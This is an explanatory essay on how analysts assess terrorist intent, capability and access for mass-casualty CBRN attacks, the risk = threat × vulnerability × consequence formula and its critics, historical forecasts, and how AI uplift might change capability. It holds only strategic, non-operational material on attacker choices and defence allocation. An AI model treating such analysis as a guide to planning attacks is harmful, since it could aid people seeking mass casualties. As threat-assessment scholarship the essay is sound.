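# Terrorist intent, capability and access in assessments of AI-enabled mass-casualty attacks

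## What do intent, capability and access mean in a threat assessment?

Threat assessment means judging who might carry out an attack, what they could do and how likely they are to try. Intelligence agencies and police forces have long assessed terrorism this way. AI developers and governments now assess AI systems too, because systems that answer technical questions might let more people carry out mass-casualty attacks, which aim to kill very large numbers of people.

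Analysts usually assess a threat using three variables. Intent is the wish and the decision to cause a given kind of harm. Capability is the knowledge, skill and organisation needed to carry out an attack. Access is the ability to obtain the necessary materials, facilities, people and tools, including AI models. A threat model combines these variables in an explicit account of who might attack, why, by what general route, and with what likelihood and consequences.

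Much of the worry concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. That label groups very different weapons together, but the more familiar "weapons of mass destruction" is a worse one. The Committee of Privy Counsellors' *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), the report of Lord Butler's inquiry into British intelligence, found that people used the phrase in so many ways that it confused readers. The word "mass" is also imprecise. Bale and Ackerman's *Recommendations on the Development of Methodologies and Attributes for Assessing Terrorist Threats* (2004), a study from the Monterey Institute's Center for Nonproliferation Studies, set no exact number and used the toll of 11 September 2001 as a rough guide.

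The US Department of Homeland Security's *Risk Lexicon* (DHS, 2010) defines capability as the means to accomplish a mission, function or objective, and intent as a state of mind or desire to achieve an objective. Its notes are more specific. They describe capability as the ability to attack with a particular method, so a group can be very capable with one kind of weapon and have little ability with another. Intent likewise applies to a type of attack or a type of target. The notes add that analysts often use "intent" to mean the likelihood that an adversary will attempt a particular type of attack. That likelihood can be low even when the desire is strong, because someone who badly wants to carry out an attack may never try if they expect to fail.

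### What analysts can see

Analysts judge intent from what people say, whom a group recruits and what it tries to buy. Statements are easy to make and may be meant to frighten or impress. Hiring a specialist costs money and risks exposure, so it probably deserves more weight. Many attackers give no warning of either sort. Canada's Integrated Threat Assessment Centre, which recommends the country's terrorism threat level, cautions that not all violent extremists broadcast their intent or leave clues, and that lone actors often radicalise in relative isolation.

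Better spying would only partly help analysts assess intent. The Committee of Privy Counsellors distinguished secrets, which an agency could in principle uncover, from mysteries, which nobody can. An existing plan is a secret, but analysts can only form a judgement about mysteries such as what a leader truly believes or how he would react in circumstances that have not arisen. Spies cannot find out whether a leader will use a weapon if he has not yet decided. The committee also warned of "mirror-imaging", the assumption that other people share the practices and values of the analyst's own culture. It thought the motives of criminal, religious or political groups were particularly hard for members of a stable society to assess.

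Capability leaves more traces than intent, such as members' training and careers, earlier attacks, money, and the ability to keep a project going for months without arrests. Past performance ought to be the best guide, but few groups have any record with CBRN weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Terrorist Motivations for Chemical and Biological Weapons Use* (2003), a briefing for the US Congress, described the evidence on what non-state groups had acquired or used as "contradictory and often sketchy", and said some of the most-cited cases had turned out to be exaggerated or unsupported.

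Analysts may also fail to recognise a capability they can see. The Committee of Privy Counsellors recalled that during the Second World War Britain's main rocket expert looked at the V-2 on the German test stands and declared that it could not possibly be a rocket. He knew only solid-fuel rockets, which were impracticable at that size at the time. The Germans had built a liquid-fuel rocket, and Britain had no expert on those.

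Evidence about access covers who holds the relevant materials and facilities, who has tried to get them, and whether anything has gone missing. It can be hard to interpret because many of these items are dual-use. As the Committee of Privy Counsellors explained, the technologies behind chemical and biological agents seldom differ from those of ordinary civilian industry, so a purchase or a building often has an innocent explanation. The value of the evidence also depends on the weapon. The Integrated Threat Assessment Centre notes that lone actors often use vehicles or knives. Nearly everybody has access to those, so an analyst learns nothing from finding that a suspect does too. Evidence that someone had access to closely guarded material would greatly reduce the number of possible suspects.

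### Wanting deaths, wanting a weapon, deciding to use it

"Intent" can refer to several different aims. A group may want to kill thousands of people and have no interest in CBRN weapons; the hijackers of 11 September 2001 used none. Conversely, whoever posted the anthrax letters in the United States that autumn used a biological weapon, but Bale and Ackerman judged that the sender had neither the intention nor the capability to cause massive numbers of casualties.

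The Congressional Research Service suggested several reasons, besides killing people, for wanting such a weapon: to cause economic damage, show strength, gain political leverage, copy other groups or emulate states. It also thought chemical and biological agents were generally more useful for spreading panic than for causing high casualties. Bale and Ackerman called it a serious mistake to assume that a group seeking CBRN weapons wants only mass casualties.

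They were just as critical of analysts who infer intention from capability. They considered this the most consequential fault in the threat assessments of the time, which focused on what terrorists could do because capability is easier to measure than intention. A group that hates a country, wants many deaths and could build a certain weapon may still not choose that weapon. An analyst also has to ask whether the weapon would serve the group's operational goals and whether its ideology permits indiscriminate harm.

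Interest in a weapon does not imply a decision to use it, since people can read about weapons, talk about them and make enquiries without any plan. Even an organised effort may not have produced a weapon. In the glossary of the Committee of Privy Counsellors, which was written with states in mind, a "programme" means that people and resources are at work under a management structure, and a "capability" means that a country could produce munitions if it wished. Neither term implies that any munitions exist.

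### The Joint Intelligence Committee's judgement

British assessments from before the 2003 invasion of Iraq illustrate these distinctions. The Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), made up of the heads of the UK's intelligence agencies and senior officials from policy departments, gives ministers a single agreed view without recording dissents. The Iraq Inquiry (2016), the official investigation of Britain's part in the war, published a series of the JIC's judgements on terrorists and unconventional weapons.

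The JIC's assessment in June 1989 implied that terrorists lacked the intent to carry out small-scale chemical or biological attacks. It did not regard skill or supply as an insurmountable obstacle, but it had no intelligence that any group made such agents, possessed them or was contemplating their use. Through the 1980s it rated the possibility of such attacks as remote.

Ten years later, in July 1999, the JIC dropped one of its key assumptions and concluded that some terrorists were no longer reluctant to cause mass casualties. But it still thought that most terrorists favoured conventional weapons over CBRN ones, and that even Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda, was more likely to use conventional weapons.

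The committee also held to its earlier conclusion that there were plenty of signs that terrorists were interested in CBRN materials, but no "comparable amount of evidence" that they had any or meant to use them. In January 2001 it said that almost all the available intelligence concerned interest in chemical and biological materials, with little on specific attack plans. It thought that media coverage exaggerated the threat. Its main exception was Bin Laden.

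That gap may exist because most of the people who took an interest never went any further. Or interest may be easier to detect, since it shows up in speeches, purchases and training that involve many people, while a handful of leaders can keep a decision to themselves. The JIC's wording is compatible with both explanations, and more reports of the same kind would not have settled the matter. The Committee of Privy Counsellors later observed that intelligence can be incomplete in ways nobody can detect.

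The judgements on bin Laden's own holdings have a different weakness. According to the Iraq Inquiry, the JIC had secret reporting in November 1998 that he might have obtained some chemical or biological material. By June 1999 it assessed that his followers had access to some, of an unspecified kind. In July it judged that he had acquired or made at least modest quantities, citing the quantity and quality of intelligence about his interest, the length of time he had been looking and the relative ease of the task. These are reasons to expect that he had succeeded, but none is direct evidence that he had the material. The committee's reasoning may well have been sound, but an analyst who infers possession from interest, even in part, cannot then count the possession as independent evidence of how serious the interest was.

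### Where access belongs

Frameworks differ in how many variables they use. DHS names intent and capability as two elements that analysts commonly consider when estimating the likelihood of a terrorist attack, and its lexicon has no entry for access or opportunity. The British police site ProtectUK lists available intelligence, terrorist capabilities and intentions, and timescale among the factors behind the UK threat level. The Committee of Privy Counsellors treated access as part of capability, counting a state as capable if it has the technical knowledge, the production facilities and the necessary raw materials.

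Other analysts treat access separately. Canada's Integrated Threat Assessment Centre combines intent and capability with "opportunity and timing", although opportunity is a broader term than access and can include the chance to reach a target. Bale and Ackerman multiply motivations by capabilities and treat opportunities to acquire materials as largely a separate subject, mainly because a different body of literature covers them. *Danger Zone*, a review from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point that covers more than 60 works, surveys the wider field, where risk is a function of threat, vulnerability and consequence, and "threat" includes all of the attacker's attributes.

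The definition of capability changes what a finding about AI means. Suppose a test shows that an AI system improves a novice's technical knowledge. If capability means knowledge and skill, the system has raised the novice's capability. If capability also requires facilities and raw materials, the system has raised only one component of it, and the novice may be no closer to an attack. Two analysts could therefore agree on every fact and still report opposite conclusions. Treating access to facilities and materials as separate from capability avoids this problem.

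Intent, capability and access are separate variables, but they affect one another. DHS uses the term "threat shifting" for when adversaries respond to an obstacle by delaying, picking another target, adding resources or changing their method. A control on materials may therefore change what a group intends as well as what it can obtain. Bale and Ackerman write that motivation and capability influence each other. Leaders who become fixated on one kind of weapon may postpone other operations and put all their effort into acquiring it. A group may also lean towards cyber-attacks because its members include several computer experts.

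### Uplift, and which variables AI could move

Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with existing tools such as web search. A correct answer from a chatbot does not by itself show uplift, because a search engine might have been just as useful. Uplift also depends on the user's expertise, since a beginner may gain a lot from an explanation that a trained scientist would find useless.

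Of intent, capability and access, AI could most plausibly change capability. AI systems can explain, plan and find mistakes on request, which could help with the knowledge and organisation an attack requires. They are less clearly able to help with practical skill, which people acquire by doing the work. The effect on access is likely to be more indirect. An AI model cannot supply guarded material or a working laboratory, but it might replace the need for some of the specialists a group would otherwise have to recruit. Developers can also grant or refuse access to the model itself.

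Of the three, intent looks the least sensitive to AI, since the grievances and beliefs behind terrorism mostly have other sources. Still, AI-written propaganda might persuade some people. And if capability can influence motivation, as Bale and Ackerman argue, a person who comes to think an attack is feasible may start to consider it for that reason.

According to the Iraq Inquiry, the JIC judged in July 1999 that the risk of CBRN terrorism had risen from a low base. It attributed part of the rise to motivation, because Islamic extremism and ethnic hatred had produced terrorists who cared less about public support, the deaths of bystanders or retaliation. It added, more tentatively, that the rise might also reflect the growing availability of information about making and using chemical and biological materials. In 2003 the Congressional Research Service raised the same concern about the internet.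 Neither body quantified how much the information helped anyone, which is what a measurement of uplift is supposed to do.

More public information about these weapons also makes the analyst's job harder. In July 1996 the JIC expected hoaxes to become harder to assess as more of this material became available. AI could add to the difficulty, because a fluent, well-informed threat is much weaker evidence that its author has some training once anyone can have software write one.

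## How are the three variables combined into an estimate of risk?

A threat assessment estimates how likely an attack is. To get from there to risk, an analyst also has to estimate whether the attack would succeed and how much harm it would do. The standard formula multiplies the three:

Risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat is the probability that someone attempts an attack in a given period, vulnerability is the probability that the attempt succeeds, and consequence is the harm a successful attack does. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance of an attempt this year, half of all attempts succeed, and a successful attack kills 1,000 people. Multiplying these gives a risk of 0.1 × 0.5 × 1,000, or 50 deaths a year. This is an average over many imagined years, with 1,000 deaths in one year out of twenty and none in the rest.

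Analysts often treat threat as a product too, multiplying intent by capability. Parnell, Borio and colleagues (2008) say in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* that an estimate of threat rests on adversaries' intentions and capabilities, and Bale and Ackerman similarly multiply motivations by capabilities. The formula has no term for access, so capability has to include it.

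Because the terms are multiplied, the risk is zero if any one of them is zero. People who want to attack but have no means of doing so pose no risk of this kind, and neither do the many specialists who have the means but no wish to use them. If an analyst instead scores intent and capability out of ten and adds the scores, a specialist with full capability and no intent gets ten points, the same as a would-be attacker who scores five on each. *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, a critique of American security spending, accuses officials of "adding, rather than multiplying, the probabilities". If an attacker must clear three independent hurdles, with a 1 in 10 chance at each, multiplying gives a 1 in 1,000 chance of clearing them all, while adding gives 3 in 10.

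True zeros are rare, however. When the Joint Intelligence Committee called chemical or biological terrorism a remote possibility in the 1980s, it still meant that the probability was above zero. An analyst who enters a zero because evidence is missing removes the risk from the calculation without reducing the actual risk. A zero also applies only to one group and one kind of attack, while the total risk includes all other groups and kinds of attack.

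The formula comes from the study of natural hazards. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) traces what may be its earliest use to nineteenth-century forecasts of flooding on the Thames. For a flood, threat is how often the river reaches a certain flow, vulnerability is the chance that the levee fails, and consequence is the damage. Engineers can estimate each from separate data and multiply them, because the river's flow does not depend on how weak the levee is. The council, which advises the US government, thought the three terms were a sound way to break down terrorism risk too. But it concluded that their product is "not an adequate calculation tool" for terrorism, because the terms depend on one another. An attacker may, for example, choose a target because it is vulnerable.

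### A worked example

Two characteristics are independent if a person who has one is no more or less likely to have the other. An invented example shows how much the risk estimate depends on whether the characteristics are independent.

In a hypothetical country of 100 million adults, 100 people each year (one in a million) want to carry out a certain kind of attack. The country has 100,000 adults (one in 1,000) capable of it. Anyone with both the wish and the ability makes one attempt, half of the attempts succeed, and each success kills 1,000 people.

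If intent and capability are independent, one in 1,000 of the would-be attackers is capable, the same share as in the general population. That gives 100 × 1/1,000 = 0.1 capable attackers a year, or one every ten years, and an expected 50 deaths a year.

Would-be attackers may be less capable than average, for example because few have the patience for long training. If only one in 10,000 is capable, expected deaths fall to 5 a year.

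In the third case, people seek capability because they have the intent. They study, recruit and practise, as Bale and Ackerman say a group may do once its leaders become fixated on a weapon. If one in 50 acquires the capability, the country has two capable attackers a year and an expected 1,000 deaths.

| How intent and capability are related | Would-be attackers who are capable | Capable attackers per year | Expected deaths per year |
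| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 50 |
| Would-be attackers are less capable than average | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | 5 |
| Would-be attackers seek capability | 1 in 50 | 2 | 1,000 |

The highest answer is 200 times the lowest, yet a survey of the country would find almost the same thing in every case: 100 people with the intent and about 100,000 with the capability. In symbols, the probability that a person has both is

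P(intent and capability) = P(intent) × P(capability | intent)

where the bar means "given". This equation always holds. The shortcut of multiplying by P(capability), the rate in the whole population, works only under independence. Without further information, the two overall rates are compatible with anything from 0 deaths a year, if none of the 100 is capable, to 50,000, if all of them are.

These numbers are made up, and different numbers would give a wider or narrower range. For comparison, the National Research Council says that uncertainty by a factor of 3 to 10 or more is not unusual in mature assessments of natural and industrial hazards.

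The same problem affects experiments with AI. Trials that measure how much a chatbot helps volunteers give evidence about the capability of people like those volunteers. The risk depends on the capability of people who want to carry out an attack, and they may be worse at using the help or much more determined to make it work.

Dependence between intent and capability can also reverse a ranking of countries by risk. Suppose that in one country of the size above, 100 people a year want to attack, and each has a 1 in 50 chance of acquiring the capability. In another country of the same size, 200 people a year want to attack, but each has only a 1 in 10,000 chance. An analyst who multiplies the overall rates gets 50 deaths for the first country and 100 for the second, and sends the money to the second. The actual expected tolls are 1,000 deaths in the first country and 10 in the second.

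Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, criticises the formula for neglecting such correlations. Cox also argues that the risks it gives for separate targets do not add up to a total, that it cannot show how best to divide a budget between defences, and that its inputs are inherently subjective and ambiguous. The attacker's skill, for example, affects both whether an attack takes place, which is part of threat, and whether it succeeds, which is vulnerability. Analysts can therefore assign skill to different variables or count it twice by mistake.

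In principle, analysts can account for correlation by estimating conditional probabilities, as in the equation above. The National Research Council accepted this but thought that feedback was harder to handle. When a defender's decision changes what the attacker does, the probabilities in the equation change too.

### The 2008 review

In 2006, DHS completed a large computer model of bioterrorism that covered 28 biological agents. The model used an event tree, a diagram in which each branching point is one step between the decision to attack and the final toll. Experts supplied a probability for each branch, including those that represented the attackers' choices.

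A National Research Council committee reviewed the model at DHS's request. Its report, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), advised against using the model for any decision until DHS corrected its faults. The main fault was that the model treated terrorists' decisions as random events, like earthquakes. The committee wrote that the probability of an adversary's choice should be "an output of analysis, not an input". An analyst should describe what the attackers want, what they can see of the defences and what limits they face, and work out from this what they would choose.

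Other criticisms concerned how DHS handled and presented the numbers. The model reported only relative risks, so officials could learn that one agent ranked above another but not whether either posed much danger. Its disease simulations required data that did not exist. It also allowed for repeated attacks, although the committee thought a first attack would change every assumption in the model.

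Parnell and colleagues, all members of the committee, illustrated the main criticism with the attacks of 11 September 2001. Beforehand, experts would have assigned small probabilities to al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center as a target and aircraft as the weapon. Multiplying these probabilities by each other and by the death toll would have made the risk look insignificant. The argument is only partly convincing. Any one attack, described in enough detail, is improbable in advance, and a low figure for it is not a mistake if the analyst also adds in the risks of the many other attacks the same group might choose. But the multiplication does mislead an official who considers and dismisses the scenarios one by one.

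In response to a draft of the review, DHS (2008) said that the intelligence analysts who supplied the probabilities had first discussed terrorists' objectives and decisions, so their probabilities already reflected an intelligent adversary. According to DHS, one committee member had defended this possibility at a meeting in 2007. DHS had also polled other risk experts and found that they disagreed about the method, which made it hard to justify discarding the whole assessment. A simpler scoring exercise that DHS had run alongside the event tree confirmed 75% to 80% of the priorities. That agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because DHS ran both exercises and may well have relied on similar judgements in each.

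DHS had a stronger case against the alternatives. The National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, a chapter of the 2008 review, proposed three. The first replaces the random branches for terrorists' decisions with choices that maximise expected damage. In the second, the defender invests first, the attacker observes the defences and chooses the most damaging option left, and the defender then limits the harm. The third uses game theory. DHS objected that such models assume an attacker who knows which choices will do the most harm, when even the US government cannot always predict that. A realistic model would need data on what terrorists believe the consequences would be, which nobody has. Sri Bhashyam and Montibeller's *In the Opponent's Shoes* notes that most models of terrorists' judgement make a related assumption, that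 terrorists are fully rational and have constant, ordered preferences.

The committee's partial answer was that a defender who prepares for the most damaging choice will do no worse if the attacker wants something else or makes mistakes. This is a good reason to use such a model to plan defences, but it does not make the model's prediction likely to be right.

Another limitation of the proposals is that they don't estimate how likely an attack is. The committee told DHS to drop the stage of the event tree that estimated how often terrorist groups begin an attack, calling it "a distracting embellishment". A model without that stage assumes that a group has decided to attack and predicts which attack will follow. It can help to divide a budget between defences, but it cannot show whether attempts are becoming more common, which is a large part of the question about AI.

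When the final review came out, DHS promised to adopt "all credible, substantiated and actionable recommendations" but did not say which recommendations it considered to be so.

### Attackers who know more than the analyst

The argument continued in the journal *Risk Analysis*, where some participants were defending their own work. Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) supported using the formula in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*. Bennett had been the programme manager of DHS's assessment. They argued that all probabilities are conditional on what the analyst currently knows, whether they concern terrorists, natural hazards or machines.

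Brown and Cox disagreed in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011). Brown had been on the 2008 committee, and Cox had listed the formula's faults. They argued that attackers act on their own knowledge, which may include things the analyst does not know and even the analyst's own results.

Suppose a defender ranks five possible attacks by likelihood and the attacker learns the ranking. The attacker might avoid the top two because the defender will be ready for them, avoid the bottom two because they will probably fail, and pick the third. The ranking would then be wrong because the attacker had seen it. An attacker with no idea what would work might instead copy the top option, which would make the ranking's first choice correct even if the ranking had been drawn at random.

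Secrecy does not solve the problem, because attackers can do their own research. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, both sides know that plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded against an undefended target. The defender can cut that toll to 100,000 for one plan by concentrating on it, or to 200,000 for each plan by splitting the defences. If the attacker knows only the odds, he will probably choose B, so the defender should concentrate on B. If he can find out beforehand whether B would work, there is a 60% chance that he will choose B, and otherwise he will fall back on A. Concentrating on B then saves an expected 540,000 lives, while splitting the defences saves 576,000. The gain is modest, and Brown and Cox acknowledge that concentrating on B is correct if the attacker's research cannot tell him much.

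They also claim that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can research both plans, because he then calls off any attack that is bound to fail. Their own numbers do not support this. The chance of an attempt falls from 100% to 72%, but every attempt that goes ahead now succeeds, so the chance of a successful attack rises from 60% to 72%.

Their most striking example uses invented records of past attacks:

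| Attackers | Type A attacks that succeeded | Type B attacks that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Type B works about twice as often as type A for both elite and ordinary attackers. Type A looks about four times as likely to succeed in the bottom row only because elite attackers nearly always chose it. A defender who has only that row will spend the money on stopping type A. If the new defences push attackers towards type B, their success rate will roughly double.

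Ezell replied that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know, and that nobody had shown that methods based on such toy examples would work for real problems. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, Brown and Cox (2011) answered that analysts cannot take account of knowledge they do not have, and that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. Both answers are correct, but a counterexample does not show how often the formula would mislead analysts, and mass-casualty attacks are too rare to check this. Brown and Cox also cited research in which experts' political forecasts did slightly worse than chance.

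They recommended that the defender list all the attack probabilities compatible with what he knows, instead of looking for a single correct one. For each possible defence, he should find the worst expected loss under those probabilities, then choose the defence for which that loss is smallest. This protects against ignorance of the probabilities, but it still depends on someone having thought of the right attacks.

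### Judging one group at a time

Bale and Ackerman avoid much of this difficulty because they never multiply the variables. They call their own formula "far too simplistic" and use it as a reminder of what to examine. They list the attributes that matter, then assess particular groups, or types of group, against them.

Under motivation, they look at a group's ideology, operational objectives and psychological propensities, including how the leaders' characters and the organisation affect each other. Under capability, they consider technical and operational ability. They sort groups into five broad types (nationalist, secular left-wing, secular right-wing, religious and single-issue), but warn that the types overlap and that groups which look alike often have quite different doctrines. An analyst has to combine the findings on motivation and capability before judging how serious the threat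 is.

This method deals with the independence problem directly, because the analyst assesses intent and capability in the same people and can see whether the group that wants the weapon also has the scientists. But it produces a judgement about one group without a probability, so analysts cannot add up such judgements into a national risk or compare them with the cost of a safeguard. The method also needs a group to study, so it is of little use for assessing a lone actor whom nobody has noticed, and many of the worries about AI concern such a person.

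The evidence for the attributes was also provisional. Bale and Ackerman's team collected and reviewed the literature in about two months in 2004, used almost no foreign-language sources, and described the result as a preliminary step towards later models.

### Numbers with a narrative attached

Because terrorist attacks are rare, many specialists favour "semi-quantitative" assessment, which combines numerical estimates with a written account of the threat. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) includes a numerical model and argues for using both. The written account adds detail and draws on national security expertise, it argues, while the numbers show how uncertain the overall estimate is and which premises the experts disagree about.

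The narrative also shows when experts have reached the same estimate for different reasons. One expert might think that would-be attackers are numerous but incompetent, and another that they are few but skilled. Both might estimate 50 deaths a year, yet they would disagree about nearly every policy. The National Research Council, which said in a 2010 review that quantitative analysis is not always the best approach, wanted DHS to record experts' assumptions about intent and capability, along with any dissent, and to track how well those assumptions held up.

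Carpenter, Carson Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose a more formal version for advanced AI. (Barry Ezell, who defended the formula, is a different person.) They worry less about wrong probabilities than about harms that nobody has thought of, which no formula can include. Under their proposal, one team would write detailed accounts of possible catastrophes. Insurance underwriters, working independently of the writers, would estimate the probability and cost of each, and decision-makers would combine the results. American insurers already do part of this, since a federal programme requires them to estimate losses from hypothetical terrorist attacks.

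Keeping the two teams apart seems wise, because a vivid, detailed story can make an event feel more likely than it is. Carpenter and colleagues support the proposal with a mathematical model rather than a trial, so it is still unclear whether underwriters can put sensible numbers on events without precedent. They start with their simplest model, which adds up the losses from catastrophes that occur at random and assumes that the size of each loss is independent of the number of catastrophes. That assumption is doubtful for terrorism, because a group with the skill to attack repeatedly could probably do more damage each time.

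## What did analysts expect before AI, and were they right?

In 1975 Brian Jenkins, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, thought it unlikely that terrorists would ever use nuclear weapons. Terrorists, he wrote, "want a lot of people watching, not a lot of people dead" (quoted in Miller, *Catastrophe Update*). Most specialists accepted this view for almost twenty years.

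The well-known terrorist groups of the 1970s, such as the IRA, Spain's ETA and Italy's Red Brigades, had political aims and needed sympathisers. Jenkins (1976), in *Terrorism and the Nuclear Safeguards Issue*, argued that mass casualties would not serve terrorists' goals and could alienate the population. He thought hoaxes and low-level nuclear incidents were more likely, and expected their political repercussions to outweigh the physical danger.

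People who quote Jenkins's line as a law of terrorism leave out his caveats. In *The Potential for Nuclear Terrorism*, Jenkins (1977) said the question of whether any existing group would go nuclear was unanswerable, and that new kinds of adversary more likely to do so might appear. He did not change his mind about the existing groups. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that he still considered the nuclear danger greatly exaggerated.

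### The "new terrorism" and its critics

In March 1995 Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway and killed 13 people. A month later an American extremist killed 168 people in Oklahoma City with a truck bomb. Several writers concluded that the adversaries Jenkins had thought possible now existed.

Bruce Hoffman, who had worked at RAND, argued that religious terrorists see violence as a divine duty and do not need the wider public to approve of it. The historian Walter Laqueur wrote in 1996 that most terrorist groups were unlikely to use weapons of mass destruction in the foreseeable future, but that some "almost certainly" would. In *America's Achilles' Heel* (1998), Richard Falkenrath, Robert Newman and Bradley Thayer accepted that such attacks were improbable because few groups had both the ability to use these weapons and the wish to kill on a mass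 scale, but they expected more groups to have both in future.

The sceptics thought this was guesswork. Ehud Sprinzak, an Israeli political scientist, complained in *The Great Superterrorism Scare* (1998) that officials started from what terrorists could do and how vulnerable cities were, and hardly asked what terrorists wanted. He saw terrorism much as Jenkins did, as psychological warfare in which a few deaths convince everyone else that they could be next. Jonathan Tucker's contributors to *Toxic Terror* (2000) used court documents and interviews to check twelve alleged cases of chemical or biological terrorism between 1946 and 1998, and found that some famous ones had probably never happened.

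### September 11 and the anthrax letters

The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed almost 3,000 people, so Jenkins's line did not apply to al-Qaeda. Hoffman and Laqueur had been right that some groups wanted to kill on a new scale, but they had linked this change to unconventional weapons, which the hijackers did not use.

A week later someone began posting letters containing anthrax to American journalists and politicians. Five people died. The sender had written "Death to America", "Death to Israel" and "Allah is great". President George W. Bush and his advisers took the letters as evidence that terrorists were now using weapons of mass destruction inside the United States. Some officials and commentators suspected Iraq.

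The FBI eventually reached a very different conclusion, naming Bruce Ivins, who studied anthrax at the US Army's own biodefence laboratory, as the culprit in 2008. It had earlier spent years investigating a former government scientist, whom the Justice Department later exonerated and paid $5.8 million. Ivins killed himself before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the case. The National Research Council reviewed the laboratory evidence in 2011 and found that the science alone could not establish where the anthrax came from.

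If the FBI is right, the letters showed what an insider could do. Ivins had acquired his skill over a long career, and his job gave him access to anthrax. An analyst who attributed the letters to al-Qaeda would have greatly raised their estimate of al-Qaeda's capability, even though the attack was no evidence of it. The FBI did not name Ivins until seven years after the attack, long after the government had made its main decisions about terrorism and unconventional weapons.

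US officials were very pessimistic in those years. Vice President Dick Cheney travelled with a full biohazard suit. In May 2003 CIA analysts reported a high probability of a CBRN attack within two years. According to the journalist Ron Suskind, Cheney said that if there was even a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda to get a nuclear weapon, the government had to respond as if it were certain. In the standard risk formula, this sets the probability to 1 and leaves only the consequence. That is a bad rule when the response could itself be a disaster, though it may be tolerable when the response would do little harm.

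The worry had some basis. Harmouch (2026), in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism*, reports that American forces found writings on chemical and biological warfare, laboratories and videotapes of experiments in al-Qaeda's compounds in Afghanistan. Harmouch argues that these finds disproved the idea that the group's interest was theoretical or exaggerated. The political scientist John Mueller, the best-known sceptic, notes in a passage reprinted by Econlib (2011) that a computer seized in Afghanistan showed a research budget of some $2,000 to $4,000 for such weapons. Al-Qaeda was interested in the weapons, but that budget suggests they were not much of a priority.

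Milton Leitenberg, a biological weapons specialist, argued in 2005 that officials had exaggerated the threat of bioterrorism and might have encouraged it. He cited a 1999 memo by Ayman al-Zawahiri, bin Laden's deputy, who wrote that al-Qaeda had noticed biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. If so, public warnings had affected the group's intent.

### Iraq and the fear of a transfer

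The fear that a state would give terrorists chemical or biological weapons was a large part of the public case for invading Iraq. Al-Qaeda had shown that it wanted mass deaths, and the American and British governments believed that Saddam Hussein had such weapons. A transfer would have combined al-Qaeda's intent with Iraq's presumed capability. In October 2002 President Bush warned that Iraq could decide "on any given day" to arm a terrorist group. In January 2003 he asked Americans to imagine the September 11 hijackers with weapons from Saddam. The following week Colin Powell, the secretary of state, reminded the UN Security Council of the anthrax letters while describing Iraq's supposed stocks.

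The argument also required that Saddam would want to give his weapons to terrorists, and the intelligence agencies were much less sure of this than the speeches suggested. The US National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002 judged that Iraq seemed, for the time being, to be stopping short of terrorist attacks on the United States. It said Saddam might help Islamist terrorists if he were desperate, as a last chance for revenge. In February 2003 the Joint Intelligence Committee told British ministers that it had no intelligence that Iraq had supplied materials for such weapons to al-Qaeda, and that the collapse of the regime would increase the risk of a transfer. These assessments implied that invading Iraq to prevent a transfer was one of the most likely ways to cause one.

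Investigators found no stockpiles after the invasion. Bush's adviser Karl Rove said in 2008 that the administration would probably have looked for other ways to constrain Saddam if it had not believed Iraq had the weapons, as quoted in a policy chapter from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank critical of the war. The invasion and the civil war that followed killed some 200,000 Iraqi civilians. They also produced al-Qaeda in Iraq, which did use crude chemical bombs.

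### Two forecasts for the whole world

Richard Lugar, who chaired the US Senate's foreign relations committee, sent a questionnaire to 132 security experts in late 2004 and early 2005. Eighty-five replied. Lugar (2005), in *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*, reported these estimates of the chance of an attack:

| Type of attack | Within 5 years: median (average) | Within 10 years: median (average) |
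| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear explosion, by any attacker | 10% (16.4%) | 20% (29.2%) |
| Major biological terrorist attack with numerous deaths | 10% (19.7%) | 20% (32.6%) |
| Major chemical terrorist attack with numerous deaths | 15% (20.1%) | 15% (30.5%) |
| "Dirty bomb" affecting a major part of a city | 25% (27.1%) | 40% (39.8%) |

The nuclear question covered attacks by governments as well as terrorists, but 79% of respondents thought terrorists were more likely to carry one out. When asked how terrorists would most likely get a nuclear weapon or the material for one, only 8 of 83 chose deliberate transfer by a state as their sole answer. Fear of such a transfer had helped to justify the Iraq war.

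Lugar also put the combined risk of an attack of any of the four types at as much as 50% over five years and 70% over ten. He had just warned that nobody could calculate this by compounding the separate answers, because the risks are not independent. Compounding the medians as if they were independent gives 48% and 67%, so his figures look very much as if he had used that method.

None of the attacks happened, as Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024) confirmed for the period up to 2024 in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*. They called the experts' predictive ability poor, partly because so few respondents answered at or near zero. That criticism seems too harsh. Someone who says 10% expects the event not to happen, and that estimate may have been reasonable even though no attack occurred.

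The other criticisms of the Lugar survey are more serious. Far more respondents chose the 50–59% range than either neighbouring range, which suggests that many wrote down 50%. Some of them may have meant only that they had no idea. Booker and colleagues reconstructed the answers from the published charts and found that the type of weapon and the time period explained just 8% of the variation. Most of the rest presumably came from differences between the experts, and Lugar had not asked them for their reasoning.

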